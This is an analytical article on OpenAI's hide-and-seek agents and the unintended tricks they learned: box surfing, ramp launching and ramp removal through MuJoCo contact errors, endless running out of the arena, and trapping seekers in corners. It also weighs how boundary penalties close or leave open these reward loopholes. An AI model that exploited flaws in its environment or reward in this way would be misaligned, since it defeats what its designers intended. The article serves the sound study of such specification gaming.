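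The full view might help because a hider inside a closed shelter can't see whether the seeker is wandering about or bringing up a ramp. A value function limited to the hider's view has to give both situations similar estimates, so it can't predict the loss before the seeker drops in, and the loss is hard to trace back to an unlocked ramp. With the whole arena in view, the estimate can fall as soon as the seeker takes hold of the ramp. A box next to a locked ramp could be a similar early sign of surfing, though OpenAI did not test that.

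The experiment does show, at least for that budget, that surfing depended indirectly on the full view. If hiders never learn to defend against ramps, seekers are under no pressure to find another way in.

The researchers also tried a simpler network. The standard one used self-attention, which weighs objects against each other before combining them. The simpler one processed each object separately and then averaged the results. It needed more episodes to reach ramp defence but slightly less time, because each step took less computation. This comparison also ends at stage 4.

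### Whether anyone else has reproduced it

No group outside OpenAI appears to have published a training run in which seekers learned to surf. Three projects came closest to repeating the experiment. *SRL* (Mei, Fu and colleagues, 2023) used the game to test a system for training agents on thousands of processors. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used a small version of the game to test a way of learning from fewer episodes. *An Extensible, Data-Oriented Architecture for High-Performance, Many-World Simulation* (Shacklett, Rosenzweig and colleagues, 2023) describes a version of the game rewritten for the team's own engine, Madrona, which runs thousands of copies at once on a graphics processor.

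| Project | Physics engine | Furthest stage reported | Surfing reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mei and colleagues | Presumably MuJoCo, as in OpenAI's environment | 4 | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Presumably MuJoCo, as in OpenAI's environment | 4, in a small quadrant game | No |
| Shacklett and colleagues | Madrona's own | None | No |

Mei and colleagues made the most direct attempt. They used OpenAI's environment settings, network and training settings, and their agents reached ramp defence up to five times faster than OpenAI had reported. When they doubled the size of the play area and kept the same computing resources, the agents took almost twice as long to learn to lock the ramps.

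However, they treated ramp defence as the solution to the game and wrote that OpenAI had discovered four stages, when it had reported six. In the larger arena they tracked progress by counting the ramps locked during the preparation phase, which would not detect box surfing. If their agents learned at the pace of OpenAI's timed run, they would have needed nearly three times as many episodes in total to reach surfing as to reach ramp defence. The absence of surfing in their experiments is therefore not evidence that it fails to reappear.

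Surfing was hardly possible in the game Chen and colleagues used. It had two hiders, one seeker, one ramp and a single box, which the hiders needed to block the door of the room. The researchers' agents went through all four stages using half as many samples as ordinary self-play.

The method behind that saving could still matter for surfing. It starts many episodes from situations reached in earlier games, and favours those where the estimates of future reward are changing fast or differ from each other. While the seekers were learning to use the ramp, for example, it often started them close to the walls. Chen and colleagues did not try it in the full game, but a similar method there might start a seeker beside a locked ramp with a box already in place, so that it would not have to discover the whole sequence at once.

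Neither project was fully independent of the original. Yi Wu, who co-wrote OpenAI's paper, is also an author of both.

Shacklett and colleagues had no such link, but they were measuring speed. Their version of the game ran at 1.9 million steps per second on one graphics card. From this they projected that the 115 billion steps needed for all the stages, which they counted as seven, would take about a day and a half, including the learning. They did not report training agents through any of the stages.

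According to the Madrona project's FAQ, its hide-and-seek game uses the project's own physics library for basic collisions and contact. The developers advise people who need more demanding physics to look elsewhere. Surfing depends on how agents push and grab, so it should carry over to a different physics engine if the new version copies those rules and the push is strong enough. If seekers also surfed in a full Madrona run, that would be good evidence that the trick does not depend on MuJoCo.

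The computing time needed for a full run helps to explain why there have been so few attempts. Shacklett and colleagues measured OpenAI's released simulator at about 6,900 steps per second on a 32-thread desktop processor. At that speed, 115 billion steps would take 193 days, not counting the time spent on learning. OpenAI also released the environment without the large-scale system it had used for training. Mei and colleagues tried existing training systems instead, and found none that could handle the game at the necessary scale. In May 2024 a user opened an issue on the game's public code, *multi-agent-emergence-environments*, asking whether anyone could reproduce the training.

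More recent work has not filled the gap. A lecture in a Stanford course, *High-Throughput World Simulation for Agent Training* (2025), uses the game as its running example but is about building fast simulators. The engine in *A High-Throughput Compute-Efficient POMDP Hide-And-Seek-Engine (HASE) for Multi-Agent Operations* (2026) appears to be for a different kind of game, in which agents look for targets on a map.

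## Ramp launching and ramp removal

OpenAI also reported two tricks with ramps that probably depend on how the physics engine handles collisions, whereas box surfing needs no error in the engine. In ramp launching, a seeker runs at a wall with a ramp and flies upward. In ramp removal, a hider pushes a ramp out through the outer wall so the seekers can no longer use it.

OpenAI described each trick in one sentence in its video captions, which Packt Hub reproduced. Hiders "abuse contact physics and remove ramps from the play area", while seekers "can launch themselves upward" if they run at a wall with a ramp at a suitable angle. Only the caption about hiders mentions contact physics, so launching may need a smaller physics error, or none. OpenAI does not appear to have published a fuller explanation, so the mechanisms below are a reconstruction based on how MuJoCo simulates contact.

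### Launching compared with ramp use

Ordinarily, a seeker using a ramp gains only the ramp's height, so the ramp has to be tall enough and in the right place. A seeker that launches itself also gains height from its upward speed, so it could rise above the top of the ramp.

Tech Monitor says launched seekers get a bird's-eye view of their opponents. If so, a launch could earn reward even when the seeker lands outside the shelter, because every step with a hider in view counts toward the reward. The seeker would not have to look down, since the test for what is in front of it ignores height.

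OpenAI doesn't say where the ramp is at the start. The seeker may run at a wall that already has a ramp beside it, or it may drive the ramp into the wall. A violent collision is more likely in the second case because the ramp is moving when it hits.

### Removal compared with the two ordinary ramp defences

In the main game, hiders can stop seekers from using the ramps within the intended rules by locking both at the edge of the play area and building their shelter at a safe distance, since a seeker could still climb a locked ramp next to the shelter. Hiders also locked the ramps at the edge in the version with food. According to *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained agents could cope with slightly more ramps than the two used in training.

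In the quadrant game, where agents can't lock ramps, the hiders take the ramp into their room instead. In Baker and colleagues' example, one hider pulls the ramp inside while the other drags a box out of a corner and passes it to its teammate. The hiders have to bring the ramp in before they block the doorways with boxes.

Ramp removal has the same purpose, but it depends on a ramp passing through something solid:

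| Defence | Version of the game | Where the ramp ends up | Can a seeker still climb it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locking at the edge | Main game | Inside the play area, locked | Yes |
| Taking it indoors | Quadrant | Inside the hiders' room | No |
| Ramp removal | Not recorded | Outside the outer wall | No |

In the main game, hiders would do better to remove the ramps than to lock them. They would have to remove both, because a seeker needs only one. Seekers would then have no ordinary way to get off the floor, so they could not surf, and the hiders would not need to lock their spare boxes.

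Reliable ramp removal would therefore also have ended the sequence of strategies at stage 4. But in the runs that Baker and colleagues report, seekers learned to surf by climbing ramps that hiders had locked. Removal must have been impossible in those runs, or too rare or unreliable to replace locking.

### How MuJoCo computes a contact

A physics engine can't follow motion continuously. It advances time in small jumps, here called physics steps, which are usually much shorter than the time steps at which agents choose their actions. MuJoCo's *Computation*, a chapter of the engine's manual, sets out a long list of calculations for each physics step. The part that matters for collisions comes down to four:

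1. The engine takes the current positions of all bodies and finds the pairs that touch or overlap. It records the distance between their surfaces, which is negative if they overlap.
2. For each pair, it works out how fast the two bodies should accelerate apart. A deeper overlap calls for a stronger push, as with a compressed spring. If the bodies are already separating, the push is weaker.
3. The solver finds a set of forces that comes as close as it can to satisfying all the contacts at once, along with other constraints such as the weld that an agent uses to grab an object.
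4. The engine updates the speed of each body, moves the body at its new speed for the length of one physics step, and starts again.

With MuJoCo's default settings, the acceleration in the second calculation is roughly

$$a = \frac{r}{T^2} - \frac{2u}{T}$$

where *r* is the depth of the overlap, *u* is the speed at which the bodies are moving apart, and *T* is a time constant of 0.02 seconds that sets how quickly the contact tries to undo the overlap. If the result is negative, the contact exerts no force, because ordinary contacts can push but not pull.

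MuJoCo's developers chose to allow overlaps, noting that real materials deform under pressure and that soft contacts make the simulation easier to use for optimisation. The current manual is much newer than the hide-and-seek game, but an older version also describes soft contacts. The manual's *Modeling* chapter says that because constraints are soft, "in principle any configuration is feasible". A ramp halfway through a wall is therefore a possible state in MuJoCo, though the solver will apply forces to separate them.

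### How two bodies come to overlap deeply

Pushing steadily is not enough. For a body pressed against a fixed surface, the manual gives the depth at rest as

$$r = a_0\,(1 - d)\,T^2$$

where *a*₀ is the acceleration that the body would have if the surface were not there, and *d* is a setting for the strength of the contact, 0.95 by default for all but the shallowest overlaps. Take the seeker from the surfing example, with a mass of 1 kg and a push of 12 newtons. It would sink into a wall by 12 × 0.05 × 0.0004 metres, or about a quarter of a millimetre. Even twenty such agents pushing on the same 1 kg body would sink it by only about 5 millimetres.

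Speed is a more promising explanation. MuJoCo detects contacts using only the positions at each physics step, not the path between them. Suppose a hider holding a ramp turns on the spot once a second, with the ramp's far corner 1.5 metres away. The corner moves at 2π × 1.5, or about 9.4 m/s, so with physics steps of 0.01 seconds it travels 9.4 centimetres between checks. It can be nearly that deep inside a wall or another agent before any contact force acts on it.

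These speeds and sizes are assumptions, not OpenAI's settings. The 0.01-second step is the longest the manual recommends with the default time constant, and a shorter step would allow less error.

At each step, MuJoCo checks for invalid or extremely large positions and speeds, and resets the simulation if it finds any. A simulation error could therefore earn an agent reward over a whole episode only if it was small enough to pass this check.

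### How a seeker might be thrown upward

Some of the launch may be ordinary physics. Suppose a ramp stands with its tall end against a wall, one metre high and sloping at 30 degrees, and a seeker runs at it at 3 m/s. If there is no friction and no bounce, the seeker keeps the part of its speed that points along the slope, which is 3 × cos 30°, or 2.6 m/s. It then goes on pushing horizontally with 12 newtons, and accelerates up the slope at

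$$12\cos 30^\circ - 9.81\sin 30^\circ \approx 5.5\ \text{m/s}^2$$

After two metres of slope, the seeker reaches the top at 5.4 m/s. Half of that speed, about 2.7 m/s, is upward and carries it another 37 centimetres into the air. The ramp has turned a horizontal push into upward speed, and the simulator modelled the contact accurately throughout. The only unrealistic part is that the seeker can push itself along without feet on the ground, which is also what makes box surfing possible.

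If the ramp twists as the seeker reaches the top, and the seeker ends up 10 centimetres deep in the sloping surface, the contact formula gives an outward acceleration of 0.1 / 0.0004, or 250 m/s². One physics step at this acceleration gives the seeker a speed of 2.5 m/s away from the surface. At the next step, the seeker is separating so fast that the formula gives a negative result, so the contact exerts no more force, but the seeker keeps the speed it gained.

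The push is perpendicular to a 30-degree slope, so its upward component is 2.5 × cos 30°, or about 2.2 m/s. This increases the seeker's upward speed from 2.7 to 4.9 m/s, enough to rise 1.2 metres above the ramp instead of 37 centimetres.

The angle of the slope matters in both parts of the example. On a steep ramp, the seeker loses more speed when it hits the slope, and the push out of the overlap is more horizontal. On a very shallow ramp, little of the seeker's speed along the slope is upward. The angle between the ramp and the wall could also matter because it affects whether the ramp jams or slides away. OpenAI's caption is consistent with any of these.

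The ordinary part of the explanation is more likely to be right, because it requires only a fast run and a fixed ramp. The overlap part would explain why OpenAI treated the behaviour as exploitation, but it requires a much deeper overlap than pushing can produce.

### How a ramp might pass through a wall

The same kind of sudden overlap could take a ramp out of the arena. For example, the corner of a ramp swinging outwards at 9.4 m/s might be 1 centimetre short of a 10-centimetre-thick outer wall at one check and 8.4 centimetres inside it at the next, which leaves the corner 1.6 centimetres from the outer face. If the engine pushes the corner towards the nearest face, it pushes outwards, though it applies no force at first because the corner is already moving that way. The wall no longer resists, and the hider can keep pushing.

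*Contact and Collision*, part of the documentation for a different simulator, ArtiSynth, describes this kind of failure. Objects that are fast or thin enough can pass through each other, or sink in so far that the simulator registers contact with the wrong side.

This is harder to apply to a whole ramp, because a good collision routine compares the complete shapes of two bodies, not just a corner. If a ramp one metre long from front to back has only its corner through the wall, the shortest way to separate the two is still to move the ramp back inside. A ramp driven straight at the wall would have to be 55 centimetres in before the shortest way out was on the far side. A corner alone could get the ramp out only if the routine chose the wrong direction.

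MuJoCo was most likely to get collisions wrong when they involved a ramp. The engine has fast, exact routines for many pairs of simple shapes, such as two boxes or a sphere and a box, but a wedge is not one of its simple shapes. Unless OpenAI built its ramps out of tilted boxes, it had to define them as meshes, and MuJoCo uses a general-purpose routine for collisions between a mesh and a box. It now has two such routines. The manual labels the older one "legacy", describes the newer one as faster and more robust, and notes that the distances the older one reports are wrong unless they are very small compared with the bodies. The hide-and-seek environment dates from 2019, so it presumably used the older routine.

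This would help to explain why both contact tricks involve ramps. Hiders would also have gained from pushing spare boxes out of the arena once the seekers could surf, but nobody reports that they did. This evidence is weak because a ramp's shape alone could explain the launching, and hiders could lock boxes instead of removing them.

The ramp's thin edge could also let it sink into a wall, even without any error in the direction of the force. If a 30-degree ramp slides edge first into the foot of a wall and its edge is 10 centimetres inside, it would have to move 10 centimetres straight back to get out, but only 5 at right angles to its own slope. A collision routine that picks the shortest way out will therefore push the ramp mostly down into the floor, and only half of the force will push it back. Under the same push, the edge would sink in several times further than a flat face. At the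 default settings that is still only a millimetre or two, so going deeper would also require speed, softer contacts or several hiders.

### What OpenAI and the press recorded

In its captions, OpenAI describes hiders running away with a box as rare but does not state how often either ramp trick occurred. The captions also omit when in training the ramp tricks occurred and whether the agents were playing the main game, the quadrant variant or an unpublished early version.

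OpenAI's post introduces the surprising behaviours with the phrase "many lessons learned along the way to this result", which suggests that the ramp tricks appeared while the team was still building the environment. But the same set of captions includes box surfing, which also appeared in the final runs, so a trick's inclusion there does not establish when it appeared.

OpenAI's social media posts of 17 September 2019 add little. The Sociable reproduces two of them. In one, OpenAI describes the agents as "using tools in the environment to break our simulated physics", and the other repeats the caption about launching. Baker and colleagues mention in their paper that agents exploited inaccuracies in the physics simulation, but they do not name either ramp trick.

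News reports add that the angle mattered for ramp removal as well. Benson writes that the agents pushed ramps through the outside walls "at certain angles", and Engadget's *OpenAI experiment proves that even bots cheat at hide-and-seek* says they shoved ramps through walls "at a certain angle". Neither quotes Baker on this point. Both articles include the same remark about human evolution, which Benson credits to an interview in New Scientist, so the detail about angles may also have a single source. It fits the idea that a corner or edge has to meet the wall in a particular way, but it would fit most other explanations too.

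Some reports assign the tricks to a stage of training, which OpenAI never did. In Hackaday's *Hide and Seek AI Shows Emergent Tool Use* (2021), hiders respond to ramp use by throwing the ramps out of the arena, and the seekers then learn to surf. But seekers need a ramp to start surfing, and in OpenAI's sequence the hiders were locking the ramps at that stage.

Engadget makes a different error in dating the ordinary defence. It reports that hiders took the ramp into their fort after about 85 million games, which describes the quadrant defence but uses a figure based on the main game. Hiders in the main game learned ramp defence after about 110 million episodes, and the 85 million figure leaves out the 25 million episodes before the first shelters.

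### Ways to prevent both tricks, and what they cost

OpenAI does not document a fix to the contact physics for either trick. The closest measure is a penalty in the quadrant game for agents that take an object outside the environment, but Baker and colleagues do not connect it with ramp removal. At the end of their paper, they suggest future research on methods for generating environments without such unwanted behaviours.

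The standard fixes are to shorten the physics steps, thicken the walls or stiffen the contacts, but they do not work equally well against the two tricks.

The MuJoCo manual describes the length of the physics step as perhaps the most important setting a user can adjust. Shorter steps make every method of calculation more accurate, but halving the step roughly doubles the computing time for the physics, a serious drawback in a game that agents play nearly 500 million times. In the launch example, the seeker leaves the overlap at 2.5 m/s, and halving the step to 0.005 seconds lowers that speed to about 2.0 m/s. Even much shorter steps would not bring it below 1.8 m/s, because the spring-like contact itself produces that much speed.

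Shorter steps would not reliably make the wall hold in the other example either. With the default time constant, a corner that hits at 9.4 m/s sinks in by 6.9 centimetres, past the middle of a 10-centimetre wall, even if the steps are infinitely short.

**Thicker walls.** Doubling the wall's thickness to 20 centimetres would solve the problem in the example. The corner would be at most 9.4 centimetres deep at the first check, less than halfway through, and the contact would then reverse its motion. This adds almost no computing time. Thicker interior walls would take up floor space, but the outer wall can be thickened outwards. The shape used for collisions can also differ from an object's physical shape, as ArtiSynth's documentation notes for that simulator, so a wall could look thin and still be thick enough to stop a ramp. Thicker walls would not prevent launching, because the overlap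 there is between a seeker and a ramp.

Halving the time constant to 0.01 seconds makes a contact four times as stiff. According to the MuJoCo manual, the simulation can become unstable if the time constant is less than twice the physics step, and the engine enforces this limit by default. Stiffer contacts therefore also require shorter steps. With both the time constant and the physics step halved, the corner would sink at most 4.7 centimetres, just short of the middle of the original wall.

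With the same change, a seeker that still ended up 10 centimetres inside the ramp would be pushed out at 5 m/s instead of 2.5. Stiffer contacts make deep overlaps less common, but each one releases more energy.

Other physics engines handle this by capping how fast the solver may push overlapping bodies apart. Rapier's *Integration parameters* describes such a cap, which keeps the solver from resolving a deep overlap "explosively". The default is 3 m/s in a world measured in metres, which would limit the 5 m/s launch but not the 2.5 m/s one. However, the cap keeps bodies overlapped for longer, so a hider would have more time to push a ramp that was already stuck in a wall.

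An engine can also detect contacts before bodies touch. Rapier does this by default within 0.02 units, which is too short for a corner that moves 9.4 centimetres per step. MuJoCo has a similar setting, called a margin, but its contact forces start at that distance. With a margin of 10 centimetres on a wall, a box pushed against it would come to rest 10 centimetres away, and a seeker might see through the gap into the hiders' shelter.

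MuJoCo has changed since the experiment. A calculation method added in September 2026, and still under development, keeps contacts stable at any stiffness and any physics step length. If a contact is too stiff for the step, the engine by default replaces it with one that does not rebound. The drawback is extra damping, which makes contacts respond more slowly.

The newer collision routine is the default, but users can switch back to the old one with a single setting. Someone could test the reconstruction directly by putting a trained hider, or just a scripted one that swings a ramp at the outer wall, in the same arena under each routine and counting how many ramps get through.

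## Leaving the play area: endless running and the boundary penalty

In endless running, a hider leaves the play area with a box and keeps running until the episode ends. According to the OpenAI caption that Packt Hub reproduces, hiders learned to do this "in rare cases" when there was no explicit negative reward for leaving. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* lists this behaviour as unwanted and adds that the hiders used the boxes to shield themselves.

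### Why running away earned reward

The hiders' reward does not depend on where they are. A hider that is out of sight earns the same reward inside a shelter as it would a kilometre away on an empty plain.

The visibility rules that Baker and colleagues describe include no limit on range, so a hider on open ground can stay in view however far it runs. This is presumably why it takes a box, which it can keep between itself and its pursuers.

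One box gives much better cover outside the arena than inside. Suppose a box is one metre wide and its nearest face is half a metre from the hider's centre. It blocks a quarter of the hider's surroundings, so a hider in the middle of the arena would need four boxes to be safe from every direction. But if the hider stands 9 metres beyond the middle of one side of the 18-metre square, the whole square fits into that quarter, and a single box would hide the hider from every seeker still inside.

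Seekers can follow the hider out, but they start late. Because of the preparation phase, a seeker has 144 steps to cover the distance that a hider covers in 240. If both start from the same spot and run in a straight line, the hider stays ahead until the end as long as its speed is at least 144/240, or 60%, of the seeker's, so it can stay ahead even if a box slows it down somewhat. A seeker only has to see past the box, not catch the hider, so two or three seekers who spread out would have a better chance.

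Hiders may have learned this only rarely because a closed shelter can earn the same +144. A hider that already knows how to build one gains nothing by leaving, at least until the seekers find a way in.

Hiders that run away for good are a problem for the designers, because without shelters the later strategies never become worthwhile. Open space also makes new skills harder to discover. For *AutoDIME*, Kanitscheider and Edwards (2022) trained agents in a quadrant game that they had enlarged from 6 metres to 9, with episodes twice as long. They explain that agents discover a skill when they happen to handle an object in a useful way, which occurs less often in a larger arena. With ordinary random layouts, 60% of their training runs reached ramp use and 25% reached ramp defence. They give no matching figures for the 6-metre arena, so the effect of size alone is unknown, but an arena with no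 edge would presumably make skills even harder to discover.

### Walls and a penalty

Early builds of the game had no boundaries, and OpenAI stopped the endless running by adding walls and a reward penalty for going outside, according to *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised their developers. Dharna and colleagues presume that the penalty was a backup to the walls.

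A backup to the outer wall would make sense, because these agents were good at getting past physical objects. A seeker that can use a ramp to climb into a shelter could climb out of the arena the same way if the outer wall were no higher than the shelter's walls.

The penalty probably did more than that, though. Baker and colleagues say they randomised the presence of exterior walls, which suggests that some arenas had none. In those episodes, only the penalty would have discouraged agents from leaving the play area.

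A hider or seeker that goes too far outside the play area receives a reward of −10. OpenAI says this penalty is meant to keep the agents' behaviour within "a reasonable space". Baker and colleagues do not specify whether it applies once or on every step an agent spends outside, and the two rules would have very different effects.

### If the agent pays once

Each step changed from seen to hidden is worth 2 points to a hider. If leaving gains *n* extra hidden steps and costs a single payment of 10, the net gain is

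$$2n - 10$$

which is positive whenever *n* is greater than 5. A lone hider that seekers would otherwise watch for all 144 steps would finish with −144. By leaving and staying hidden it would finish with 144 − 10 = +134.

The delay in rewards hardly changes this. Training multiplies the value of a reward by 0.998 for each step an agent has to wait for it. A hider that incurs the boundary penalty at the start of the episode waits 96 steps for its first reward, so each extra hidden step is then worth about 1.65 points instead of 2. It would need seven extra hidden steps to come out ahead, compared with six for a hider that left later.

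A one-time penalty also gives the hider no reason to come back, because after the penalty, every further step outside is as good as a step inside. The seekers face the same choice, and they should follow if they expect to keep the hider in view for more than five extra steps. The chase would then continue outside, and everyone who left would have lost 10 points.

The effect of the penalty also depends on which agents receive it. If it applies only to the agent that leaves, that agent breaks even at five extra hidden steps, no matter how many teammates go with it. If each departure takes 10 points from every member of the team, three hiders who leave together lose 30 points each and need more than 15 extra hidden steps to come out ahead, which is still a small part of an episode.

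The penalty has another loophole if it follows the rule that nobody receives any reward during the preparation phase. A hider could then leave the play area during the first 96 steps without being penalized, and if the penalty applied only at the moment of crossing, the hider would never be penalized for leaving.

### If the agent pays on every step

When the −10 applies on every step outside, a hider's reward for one step is as follows, assuming that its teammates are hidden:

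| Where the hider is | Hidden | Seen |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the play area | +1 | −1 |
| Outside the play area | −9 | −11 |

An agent always scores lower by staying outside the play area than by staying inside. Even a hidden hider outside scores 8 points a step less than a hider in full view inside. A hider that spent all 144 steps outside without being seen would score −1,296, against −144 for one that stayed inside and was seen throughout. A seeker outside scores −9 a step even with a perfect view of a hider.

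The result is the same if the whole team's rewards are added together. Suppose one of three hiders is in view and could hide by leaving the play area. Each hider would gain 2 points a step, or 6 in total, but the one that left would lose 10. If the penalty applied to all three, the team would lose 30. For a hider that considers only its own reward, any penalty above 2 points a step would be enough, so a penalty of 10 is much larger than necessary.

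A brief trip outside could still pay. A hider that spends *k* steps outside and gains *n* extra hidden steps over the whole episode has a net gain of

$$2n - 10k$$

so it needs more than five extra hidden steps for each step outside. Slipping round the end of a wall in three steps would be worth it if that kept the hider out of sight for at least 16 steps that it would otherwise have spent in view. This is a long way from endless running, and the designers would hardly have minded it.

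The penalty doesn't stop hiders from carrying a box around as cover inside the play area, as they did in some games without walls.

### Which rule OpenAI probably used

The −10 penalty more likely applies at every time step than only once. Baker and colleagues give it in the same passage as the +1 and −1 rewards for being hidden or seen, which apply at every step even though the passage doesn't add "per time step". OpenAI's released code also makes a repeated penalty more likely, because it adds rewards and game rules through wrappers, layers of code around the simulation that run at each time step. A penalty written this way repeats for as long as the agent is outside, unless the programmer also records which agents have already been penalised.

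The hiders' behaviour is consistent with this. When the seekers learned to surf, lone hiders often ran out of time to lock all the boxes. If leaving had incurred only a single penalty of 10, such a hider would have done better to leave, at least where no outer wall stopped it. Baker and colleagues don't report hiders leaving in the final runs, where they learned to lock more boxes instead. But this is weak evidence, since walls may have been enough to keep hiders inside most arenas, and a rare habit would be easy to miss among hundreds of millions of episodes.

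The wording "agents are penalized" if "they go too far outside" most naturally means that each agent is penalized only for its own position. Under a per-step rule, which agent receives the penalty makes little difference to the outcome.

The boundary rule has to make being outside the play area worse than anything that can happen inside it, and the obvious simpler rules don't do this. If the episode ended as soon as anyone left, a hider in view could stop losing points by running out of the arena. If a hider outside counted as seen, it would earn −1 a step, the same as a hider in view inside, and would have no reason to return.

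### The penalty on objects in the quadrant game

In the main game, the boundary penalty does not prevent ramp removal. It applies to agents, so a hider that pushes a ramp out through the wall and stays inside loses no reward.

The quadrant game has a broader rule, which gives hiders and seekers a negative reward if they leave the environment or take an object outside it. Baker and colleagues do not give the amount. Kanitscheider, who worked on both projects, and Edwards put it at −10 for either offence in their modified version.

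The effect on ramp removal again depends on how often the penalty applies. If it applies only once, removing the ramp is worthwhile for the hiders whenever it gains them more than five extra hidden steps. It could easily gain them that many in the quadrant game, because there is only one ramp and the seekers can't climb into the hiders' room without it.

If the penalty repeats at every step the ramp is outside, removing the ramp can't benefit the hiders once the seekers are free to move, because they would gain at most 2 points a step and lose 10. They would also have trouble undoing the mistake, since someone would have to go outside to fetch the ramp and incur the separate penalty for leaving the play area.

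Working out who took an object outside is hard, because two agents may have pushed it, or one may have thrown it against a wall and let go. A simple program would probably check only where the objects are and penalize every agent when one is outside the play area. The seekers would then lose reward for the hiders' trick, which seems unfair, but the penalty would still deter the hiders, because each agent learns to increase its own reward and a seeker's loss of 10 points does not make up for a hider's loss of 10.

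The same rule also penalizes endless running when the hider takes a box with it, since the box is then an object outside the play area. If this penalty is added to the one for the hider leaving, the hider would lose 20 points a step.

The quadrant hiders learned to take the ramp indoors, which incurs no penalty under these rules and keeps it from the seekers just as well as throwing it out of the play area. Baker and colleagues did not train agents in the quadrant game without the penalty, so we can't tell whether the hiders would otherwise have thrown the ramp out.

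### Using food to keep hiders in place

Rewards can also keep agents in a particular area. In one of OpenAI's food variants, three hiders and two seekers played in an arena with no outside walls and eight long boxes. A single food pellet lay in a central square, and when a hider ate it, another appeared elsewhere in the square. Hiders could eat only while they were all hidden, so the best plan was to build a fort large enough to enclose every place the food might appear.

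Whether they did so depended on the size of the square:

| Side of the food square, as a share of the arena's side | What the hiders learned | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | A fort around the whole square | 1.5 × 10¹⁰ |
| 1/5 | A fort around the whole square | 4.5 × 10¹⁰ |
| 1/4 | A small fort for themselves, ignoring the food | Not given |

Increasing the square's side from a sixth to a fifth lengthened its perimeter by only 20%, but the hiders needed three times as much training. At a quarter, they gave up on the food. The extra reward could influence where hiders built their fort, but only if they were able to build the fort it required.

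### The food protection game

OpenAI then designed a game scored only on food, so being seen no longer mattered. Fifty pellets lay scattered over a central square with sides two-thirds as long as those of the walled arena. Whenever a seeker collected a pellet, each of the two seekers gained 3 points and each of the three hiders lost 3, so collecting all the pellets was worth 150 points to each seeker.

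An episode lasted 200 steps. For the first 100, the preparation phase, only the hiders could move. Both teams could move for the next 40. For the last 60, the hiders had to stand still while the seekers gathered food.

The designers wanted the hiders to use the seven long boxes to build a large fort around as much of the food as possible. To keep the hiders in the food region, they added a boundary penalty of −1 for hiders that came too close to the wall after the preparation phase.

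The hiders never built the large fort. Instead, they learned to deal with the seekers before the seekers could move:

1. They search the arena for the two seekers.
2. Two hiders push the seekers into a corner. The seekers can't act during the preparation phase, but their bodies can still be pushed.
3. The third hider follows at a distance, then quickly fetches a box to close off the corner, leaving the other two a way out.
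4. The hiders secure the trap with a second long box.

Baker and colleagues wrote that this was "completely surprising to us", but it takes far less building than the intended solution. If the arena were 9 metres across, the food square would have a perimeter of 24 metres, and each of the seven boxes would have to cover about 3.4 metres of it. In a corner, the arena's walls form two sides, so a pocket 2 metres square would need only 4 metres of boxes.

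The researchers also tried the game without the penalty, and with the penalty in force throughout the episode:

| When the boundary penalty applied | How the hiders trapped the seekers | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Never | One hider stayed inside the trap with the seekers | 3.5 × 10¹⁰ |
| After the preparation phase | All the hiders got out before closing the trap | 7 × 10¹⁰ |
| Throughout the episode | The hiders stayed near the centre and pushed the seekers with a long box | 1.4 × 10¹¹ |

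Each extension of the penalty doubled the training needed, but the hiders still trapped the seekers in a corner every time. If a sample is one time step of the game, training took 175 million, 350 million and 700 million episodes in the three settings. The last figure is more than the total number of episodes in OpenAI's run of the main game. Baker and colleagues give only one figure for each setting and don't report how much results varied between runs, so the exact doubling may be partly luck.

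The hiders' methods changed because of what the penalty covered. When it applied only after the preparation phase, hiders could avoid it by pushing the seekers into the corner before that phase ended. But if the −1 applied on each step, a hider shut in with the seekers would lose up to 100 points by the end of the episode, and it could not leave during the last 60 steps. This is probably why the third hider learned to leave its teammates a way out.

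When the penalty applied from the start, pushing a seeker into the corner by hand also incurred it. But the penalty depended on the hider's distance from the wall, not the seeker's or the box's, so a hider holding a long box could press a seeker into the corner from several steps away. The penalty gave hiders a reason to use the box as a tool, though learning to steer it took them longer.

The penalty in hide-and-seek was better targeted, because endless running requires leaving the play area. Trapping the seekers requires them to be in the corner, and no penalty based on the hiders' position addresses that directly. Raising the penalty from −1 to −10 would probably not have helped much, since hiders pushing with a long box could already avoid most of it.

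A more direct fix would be to make the seekers impossible to push during the preparation phase, for example by locking them in place like boxes. The hiders could still build a trap around a seeker where it stood, but without the corner they would have to close more sides, and two seekers standing far apart would need two traps. Keeping the seekers out of the arena until the preparation phase ended would leave the hiders nobody to trap during that phase, though they would still have 40 steps to try to trap seekers that could run.

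## Why box surfing was called a strategy and the other tricks bugs

OpenAI kept box surfing in its hide-and-seek game and counted it among the agents' strategies. It changed the game to stop hiders from running away, and it described both ramp tricks as exploitation:

| Trick | What it relies on | What OpenAI did about it | How OpenAI described it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box surfing | Agents can push themselves along without touching the floor | Left it in the game | The fifth of six strategies, but also a surprising and an unwanted behaviour |
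| Endless running | Hiders earn the same reward wherever they hide | Added walls and a penalty for leaving | A surprising and unwanted behaviour |
| Ramp removal | Probably an error in how the engine handles a ramp hitting a wall | Tried to fix the physics | "Ramp exploitation" by hiders |
| Ramp launching | Probably a fast run up a fixed ramp, perhaps helped by a collision error | No known change | "Ramp exploitation" by seekers |

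Synced's *Why Playing Hide-and-Seek Could Lead AI to Humanlike Intelligence* (2019) describes hiders pushing a ramp against the walls at a corner until it passed through and disappeared. Yi Wu, a co-author of the hide-and-seek paper, said that nobody knows about such flaws in advance, and that the team found this one by watching what the agents had learned to do. "Then we try to fix the physics," Wu added, without explaining what the team changed or whether it worked. The comment follows a description of ramp removal, so it may not apply to ramp launching.

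The same method presumably revealed box surfing. A seeker gliding across the floor on a box, with nothing visibly moving it, must have looked about as odd as a vanishing ramp. OpenAI could have stopped box surfing with a small rule change, such as disabling the grab for any agent off the floor, but apparently chose not to.

### Two descriptions of surfing

Baker and colleagues present box surfing as stage 5 of the agents' emergent strategy in the results section of *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*. In the closing discussion, they mention it alongside hiders running away with boxes and agents exploiting inaccurate physics. They call all of these "unwanted behaviors" and suggest research into ways of generating environments without them.

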